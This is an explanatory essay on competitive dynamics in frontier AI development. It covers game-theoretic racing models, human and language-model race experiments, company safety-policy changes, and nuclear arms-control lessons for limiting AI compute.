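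Faster news usually helps cooperation but can also hurt it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can only stop for good, and that learn of a rival's decision to stop after a random delay. A company that stops first loses ground during the delay and still faces the risk of disaster, because its rival is still racing. If news is slow enough, neither company wants to go first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. But if each company is sure that the other is rational, this happens only when news is extremely slow. In the paper's example, the average delay must be more than 15 times as long as the average race takes to end in disaster.

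Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. They can still cooperate if both stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or if one stops first and hopes the other follows. Finding out quickly whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to go first. But it also tempts each company to keep going past the agreed date until it has checked that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

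Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each company sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. When the average delay in news is longer than 2.3 units of time, an agreed date can work, though racing to disaster is also possible. When the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than about 0.6. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse. This problem arises only when trust is very low, and in the example it disappears once each company sees more than about a 12% chance that its rival is rational.

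Delay also matters between countries. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that as compute grows, countries have less time to respond to a secret advance during a pause.

### The contest and the shared hazard

Companies may race because they want to win, or because they ignore the danger they create for others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) separates these two causes. Its model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

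Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Companies that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys every company's business. The danger comes partly from powerful systems in use and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both over time.

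A month's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the total hazard by enough. A common rule for all companies should accept the month if the hazard falls by at least 0.25%, which is simply the cost of waiting a month for the profits. A company that sets its own speed requires a reduction of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the 0.25% cost of waiting. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much as under the common rule. Of this, 0.25 percentage points are the cost of waiting, 0.5 arise because each company ignores the other two companies' losses from a catastrophe, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest.

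These requirements lead to very different speeds:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
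| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is close to a halt at first. The takeoff still finishes because compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months each company has nearly 3,000 times its starting compute. A rule that allows only one extra year achieves far less, leaving an almost even chance of catastrophe.

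The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes multiply each other. Making the prize independent of speed removes the contest and lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If companies instead kept competing for the prize but counted all the harm their own research might do, the risk would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan also gives the average of the two shares, 65%.

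### More companies, open publication and one company's restraint

In this model, each company races harder when it has more competitors, partly because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Each new company brings its own compute, whereas companies in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues share a fixed stock. If each additional company also adds its own hazard, companies may devote less compute to the race as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with one to five companies.

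If every company immediately published all its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems, so the company would take the full hazard into account. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Gan treats this as an ideal case, because real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves. The model also leaves out that published discoveries would reach foreign rivals. That would be a serious objection for anyone worried about China.

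Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If one company makes a milder cut, to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

Other models give different results for a company that slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals also slow down if the company's commitment is convincing, which can leave every company better off, according to UChicago News. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival may match the slowdown or ignore it, depending on what it expects. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is modest compared with the value that every surviving company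 keeps. Theory therefore can't settle whether others would slow down too if a company such as Anthropic went first. But none of the three models supports the claim that one company's restraint is always useless, and in Gan's, the risk falls even when rivals keep racing.

The companies in Gan's model, however, can't retaliate. Each chooses one share of compute for the whole takeoff and keeps to it, so a grim trigger is impossible. This is one reason a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would fail in the model, because a company that broke it would gain an advantage and the others couldn't respond. If real companies can watch and respond to each other, Gan's results may be too pessimistic about voluntary restraint.

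More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race either. If every company spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their capability research from 50% to 75% by taking compute away from their customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

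### Judgments behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% risk are assumptions that Gan fed into the model, and only the figures for the other cases are results, so the contrast between 18 and 69 months doesn't measure how much competition speeds up AI. Both assumptions, along with the number of companies and a 40% risk under strict regulation, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Its forecasters said they were highly uncertain and offered the numbers "for the sake of example".

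Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match that figure. The contest was left to account for whatever the other causes couldn't, so its large share of the 8.3% follows mostly from this choice. The finding would be more convincing if someone had separately estimated how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company.

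Different assumptions change the sizes of the effects more than their direction. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and again leaves a risk of 4%. When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, companies would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without the contest, so the contest is no longer needed to explain the race. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes have been 5% to 10%, although these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

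Making safety research less productive matters more. If it taught companies nothing, slowing down would increase the danger in Gan's model, because they would spend longer with hazardous systems and be no better prepared. Gan also stops counting the danger once AI surpasses human scientists, assuming that an AI still under control then can help align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both the hope that safety research can succeed with present methods and the idea that the danger ends there. Their disagreement with supporters of pacing is therefore mostly about the inputs to such a model, and better game theory won't resolve it.

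Models of this kind are better at showing what is possible than at predicting what will happen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that two companies interested only in profit can pace indefinitely without a government, under conditions that aren't contradictory or absurd. This refutes the claim that competition makes a race inevitable. But nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real AI companies, so the proof doesn't show that pacing can last between them. Similarly, RAND suggests from its model of competing countries that incentives will continue to favour acceleration, but acknowledges that the model doesn't capture the full complexity of the present race.

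Supporters of pacing should worry most about the assumption that both companies always know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work. A company that believes it is pacing may look to its rival as if it is racing, and a grim trigger would then start a permanent race by mistake. A rule that forgave a first offence would make such accidents less likely, but it would also reduce the penalty for deliberate cheating.

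## How people, AI models and companies behave when they compete

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models work out the best response to anything a rival might do. Real people may instead copy the rival, or take desperate risks once they fall behind. Researchers have begun to test this with volunteers, AI models and policy experts. The safety promises that AI companies have made and changed since 2023 are also evidence of how they behave.

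### People in a miniature AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. The rules were as follows:

- Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half.
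- Each round also paid a few points. Two Safe players earned 1 each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
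- The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

The main analysis covers 338 of the 340 people who finished the race. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and the 8-point gap between it and the others is small for such a large difference in risk.

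The 90% maximum also makes the game sound more dangerous than it was. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs, and the risk of that is only 10%, so they average about 99 points. A player who chooses Unsafe in every round averages only 12. A careful, selfish player would therefore take some risk even in the most dangerous group, and frequent Unsafe choices don't prove that people were reckless.

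The rival's last move best predicted what people did. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance from 50% to about 70%. People's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, made no detectable difference.

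The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each further step a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern if anything ran the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results are ideas to test in another experiment more than firm findings. Everyone in the study had a rival, so it can't show how many people would have chosen Unsafe without one.

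The biggest difference between the game and the AI race is who bears the risk. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the chances, and losing the race was safe. A disaster with superintelligence would also hurt people who had taken no chances. That could make people more reckless, because others would bear part of the harm and playing Safe would no longer protect them from a rival's risks. It could also make them more careful, since many people who would gamble with their own £2 would not gamble with a stranger's life. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

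### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table compares six of them with people. The seventh was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its results fell between those of the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
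|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | How far ahead or behind it was |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| People | 56% | The rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | The maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk |

Some models responded to the level of risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost never choosing it. A game-theory model of the same race predicts a sharp switch, from 98% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. People's choices did not change between those two levels.

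GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it hardly reacted to its rival's last move, which was the strongest influence on people's choices. The models also behaved much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their pattern of moves and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two.

Small changes in the models' instructions could outweigh every other factor. The researchers added a sentence describing how the executive running the company felt about risk. The boldest description led to a rate of Unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points higher than the most cautious one, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured taste for risk had barely predicted their choices.

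It is also unclear how well the models understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues tested this closely only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. A model could therefore make a sensible-looking series of moves without correctly tracking the state of the race.

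This matters if leaders ask AI whether to speed up. A government might get cautious advice from one model and aggressive advice from another, and one line in the prompt describing the minister as bold might reverse either. If every leader used the same model, they might all make the same mistake, whereas in a large group of human executives some would probably hold back whatever the others did. However, the study didn't test advice directly, and five of its seven models were small and cheap. A stronger model that could run calculations might give more consistent answers.

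### Experts play out the race

Role-playing exercises are less controlled, but they include factors the experiment omits, such as diplomacy, export controls and the threat of war. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Each team was racing to build AGI, and within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

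*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilizing, that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests are hard to align with those of their countries.

The Paris session shows that former officials and AI researchers can end up racing, but games like this are a poor guide to how often real leaders would. The study relies on what the facilitators noticed, so its lessons depend partly on which events they chose to stress. Players who have read a lot about AI races may behave the way they expect people in a race to behave. Players also lose nothing if the game's world is destroyed, and a team that breaks an agreement doesn't have to deal with the other side again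 in later years.

Participants in a RAND exercise disagreed about whether to race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same scenario, in which participants had to advise the American president. They received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for support.

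The participants' advice depended on what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. People who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so quick that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

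The same news led some people to race and others to seek a deal. But the scenario assumed a Chinese crash programme, which is one of the most doubtful claims in the case for racing. Participants questioned whether the technical claims were true and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly, but a real president might have to decide before anyone had checked.

### Promises that depend on rivals

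AI companies' written safety policies show how they expect to respond to one another. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

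Critics objected to the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions make it harder to abuse, but they may fail when they are needed most. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may seem to add little to the overall risk, so the check on overall risk becomes easier to pass. If every company stayed slightly more careful than its least careful competitor, each could keep a promise like this while standards fell across the industry. The clause also does not deter rivals the way the bakers' grim trigger does, because a developer that wants fewer safeguards has little to fear from a rival that relaxes its own.

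Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

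- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
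- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting models against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on with weak safeguards, those with the weakest would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, before it actually faced that choice.

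Anthropic kept some limits. It now publishes what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. It also said it would aim to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry whenever it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still included an appendix on such commitments.

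In game theory terms, Anthropic replaced a promise to halt alone with a promise to hold back if the others do. That is how a player should behave in a stag hunt, and it has some value if rivals make matching promises. But it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. The outcome then depends on how confident each company decides it must be in its competitors' behaviour before it holds back.

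### When safety practices spread

Competition can also raise standards, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In his November essay, he describes one way this works. When someone turns down other job offers and joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

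Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy within a few months of the policy's announcement. Some companies also introduced filters that block help with biological weapons, much like the ones Anthropic had developed. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

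It is harder to tell how much of this Anthropic caused. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind didn't publish its own until May 2024. The British government had also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the international summit it hosted in November 2023, so the companies had more than one reason to write them. Amodei also has an interest in people believing his story about job candidates. Still, the order of events fits his account and is difficult to explain if competition only ever drives standards down.

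The safety practices that spread most easily seem to be those that companies can adopt without giving up much. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 without waiting for its rivals, and later said the cost had been reasonable. A framework document costs a large company very little, but a pause could make it lose its lead. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anyone had tested whether rivals would copy it. A race to the top may therefore improve safeguards considerably without slowing development.

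Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it is in the lead, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If that is true, outsiders would still need to know what it gave up, and when, to judge the size of the sacrifice.

### Did development slow after September 2026?

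The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all spoke in favour of slowing down in September 2026. Two months later, Amodei was still writing that "we need to" slow down. By then, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and the company had taken what he called first steps towards limits that he wanted governments to make law. The evaluators' work may make a later slowdown easier to check, but it doesn't itself slow development. Amodei also wrote that everything was happening faster than in Anthropic's early years, but that comparison doesn't show whether the pace changed between August and November.

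Release dates are a poor measure of speed over so short a period. A model released in October was probably mostly trained before the September statements. A company can also release fewer models while its internal research speeds up. Spending responds even more slowly, because companies order chips and plan data centres years in advance. It might also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a loss of investor confidence.

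A more useful figure would be the share of compute that each company uses to make its models more capable, which is what companies choose in Gan's model. AI companies generally keep this share secret. Until they publish it or let outsiders measure it, the September statements show only that leaders were willing to endorse a slowdown, which is much weaker evidence than an actual slowdown would be.

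### Competition, profit or sincere belief?

Companies usually blame competition when they weaken their promises. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, and OpenAI's clause mentions rivals. If competition is the reason, a company should be willing to accept a strict rule that binds everyone. Anthropic has asked for laws that would limit its own work, but opponents of California's 2024 safety bill resisted a rule that would have covered every developer of powerful models.

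Commercial gain could also explain much of the same conduct, since even a company with no rivals might relax a safeguard that cost it money. Anthropic kept the protections it could afford and dropped the promise that might have become very expensive. A company protecting its profits would do that, but so would one that feared losing its place at the frontier to a less careful rival. The two motives are hard to separate because revenue pays for the compute that keeps a company in the race. Commercial gain can also favour safety, if Amodei is right that careful companies attract better staff and more customers.

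Some changes may reflect a sincere judgment that a risk was low. The OpenAI update that introduced the clause about rivals also made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory, and Fortune reported criticism of that too. A company might do this because it thinks the danger is small or that other measures address it better. Low risk is a much less convincing explanation of Anthropic's decision in February 2026, because the company said in the same announcement that it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risks were low.

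Amodei, by contrast, says he believes that people can build AI safely and that the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier. He may well be sincere, but the belief also favours continuing, as it does for the rival leaders in Tan's account. A binding limit on every American company would help distinguish these motives. Companies that had kept racing only because they feared one another should welcome it, while those that mainly wanted revenue, or thought the danger slight, would have reason to lobby against it.

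## What nuclear arms control limited: delivery systems

Any binding limit on AI would have to restrict something that rivals can count. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. In 1946 they discussed putting the whole technology under international control, and the talks failed within months. Their later treaties were narrower and mostly limited delivery systems, the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads.

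### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a group of experts, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their answer, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The experts thought inspections alone would never be enough. They wanted a United Nations agency to own every uranium mine and refinery and to carry out all the work that could lead to a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would gain an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation more than on punishment.

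President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it. On June 14 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his version, violators faced swift punishment, possibly an atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources.

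Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

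The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. The United States could have continued making bombs through most of the process while learning where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and laboratories, which would have helped it plan an attack. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium reserves, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN agency. But a fairer plan would probably have failed too, because Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials were also reluctant to give up their bombs, which they thought they needed to deter the large Soviet army.

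Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved international control. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. They think an agreement would have been easier if the two sides had been equally strong. The lesson they draw for AI is that a frightening new technology can quickly turn a radical proposal into official policy and win over even hard-headed officials, but that this support may not last. They also warn that this is a single case, and that a few accidents could have changed the outcome.

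*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a rival won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Chinese officials and state media made much the same complaint about Amodei's plan to pace AI while restricting China's chips.

### Why the treaties counted launchers

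Nuclear delivery systems are harder to hide than warheads, which are small enough to move by truck and store in any guarded building. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes months to build. Submarines that carry long-range missiles are more than 100 metres long and come from a handful of shipyards, and heavy bombers need long runways. By the mid-1960s American and Soviet satellites could photograph all of these. Limiting delivery systems also restricted what each side could do with its warheads, because a warhead can't reach another continent without something to carry it.

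SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, included a five-year freeze on missile launchers, meaning silos and the launch tubes on submarines. According to the treaty text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618, counting those under construction. Neither could start building more land-based launchers. Both could add some submarine launchers, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

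The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. The United States could accept this because it had more advanced missiles and more bombers, which the agreement didn't cover. The agreement also left out missiles carried on trucks or trains. American negotiators wanted to ban these because limits on them would be hard to verify, but the Soviet side refused.

Later treaties covered more weapons and set lower limits:

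| Treaty | Main limits on each side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Land-based launchers: 1,054 American, about 1,618 Soviet. Submarine launchers: 710 American, 950 Soviet | Both sides kept to it beyond its five-year term |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 | The US Senate never approved it, but both sides broadly observed it until 1986 |
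| INF (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | Ran from 1994 to 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with 1,550 warheads | Ran from 2011 to February 2026 |

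Even the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, didn't abolish their warheads, because each side could remove the nuclear device before destroying the missile. A complete ban was easier to check than a numerical limit, since finding a single forbidden missile would prove a violation.

### How MIRV got round the freeze

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, which are missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The agreement allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles, so the United States could add warheads by putting MIRVs in its existing silos and submarines, without adding launchers.

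By the late 1970s it had put missiles with three warheads in 550 of its 1,054 silos. Another 496 of its 656 submarine launchers held missiles with about ten warheads each. The table compares this force with one that had a single warhead, or a cluster aimed at a single target, on every missile:

| American missiles | Launchers | Separate targets before MIRV | Separate targets in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
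| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| On submarines | 656 | 656 | about 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,300 |

The United States could thus aim at about four times as many targets with the same number of launchers. According to US government counts, which include bomber weapons, the American strategic arsenal grew from about 5,700 warheads in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet arsenal from about 2,500 to 5,000.

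The American lead in MIRVs didn't last. The Soviet Union first tested them in 1973, and its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. By the mid-1980s about 1,400 Soviet land-based launchers held some 6,400 warheads. American planners now feared that a small part of the Soviet force could destroy most of their silos in a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRV.

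Satellites couldn't see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone, but each side could observe the other's test flights, so SALT II based its counting rule on tests. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, counted a launcher as a MIRV launcher if it was of a type developed and tested for launching MIRVs, even if the missile inside had only one warhead. Each side could have up to 1,200 MIRV launchers, at most 820 of them on land. Existing types of land-based missile could carry no more warheads than they had carried in tests by May 1, 1979. Each side could introduce one new type of land-based missile with at most ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry at most 14.

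This rule made evasion harder but still allowed large arsenals. A country with 820 ten-warhead missiles on land and 380 fourteen-warhead missiles on submarines would have complied with more than 13,500 warheads. START I finally limited warheads directly, though it assigned an agreed number to each type of missile instead of counting the warheads on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* explains that the Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, so the limit of 154 such missiles meant 1,540 warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which required inspectors, but it counted each bomber as one warhead even though a bomber could carry many more.

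### Limiting defences

The other half of SALT I was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Such defences gave the other side a reason to build more missiles. If the Soviet Union could shoot down 100 warheads, the United States could restore its threat by adding another 100. MIRV was partly a response to Soviet work on defences. Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007) describes the treaty as an attempt to end a defensive competition that threatened to intensify the offensive one.

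According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, each side could have two defensive sites with 100 launchers each. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The negotiators also had to limit radars, which both sides needed for other purposes. They multiplied a radar's average power by its antenna area and generally banned radars of one type above three million watt-square metres, with exceptions for tracking objects in space and checking compliance. Proposals to limit training compute similarly use a physical measurement as a proxy for a dangerous capability.

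The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to discuss limits on any future missile defences that used new physical principles, but they still had a long dispute in the 1980s over President Reagan's plans for defences in space. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise try to remove a reason for racing, for example by banning the use of AI to track a rival's nuclear submarines. Such a ban might ease the fear of a disarming attack, but compliance would be much harder to check than with a ban on large radars.

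### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. A few days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions.

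On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that their declaration set no timetable and that they announced no plans for arms control talks. In early December there were still no negotiations on limits.

China has little reason to accept a cap. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return for a halt to their own build-up. In a possible sign of movement, Xi's statement at the summit didn't repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate, according to the Arms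 Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, wants the five main nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing delivery systems. The promise matters because some American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, so a freeze on missiles alone would leave the same gap as SALT I.

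### What an AI agreement could count

A good limit falls on something that outsiders can count, that a developer needs, and that it can't easily replace. Launchers met the first two requirements well. MIRV showed that they met the third one badly, because better missiles could replace additional launchers. The obvious candidates for AI each have a weakness too:

| What to limit | Can outsiders count it? | Do frontier developers need it? | What could replace it? |
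|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Fairly easily at the factory, less easily after sale | Yes, in large numbers | Faster chips, better algorithms |
| Data centres | Yes, if they are large | Yes, for the largest projects | Many smaller sites linked together |
| Training compute | Only with access to the chips or reliable records | Yes, but the amount needed for a given capability falls | Better algorithms and data, more compute when the model runs |
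| Measured capability | Only with access to the model, and tests can miss abilities | It is the result that the limit is meant to control | Nothing, but a developer could hide it |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to missile launchers. Few companies can make advanced chips, and frontier developers need many thousands of them. A treaty that only counted chips would fail quickly because each generation is faster than the last. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead measures all chips against the H100. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

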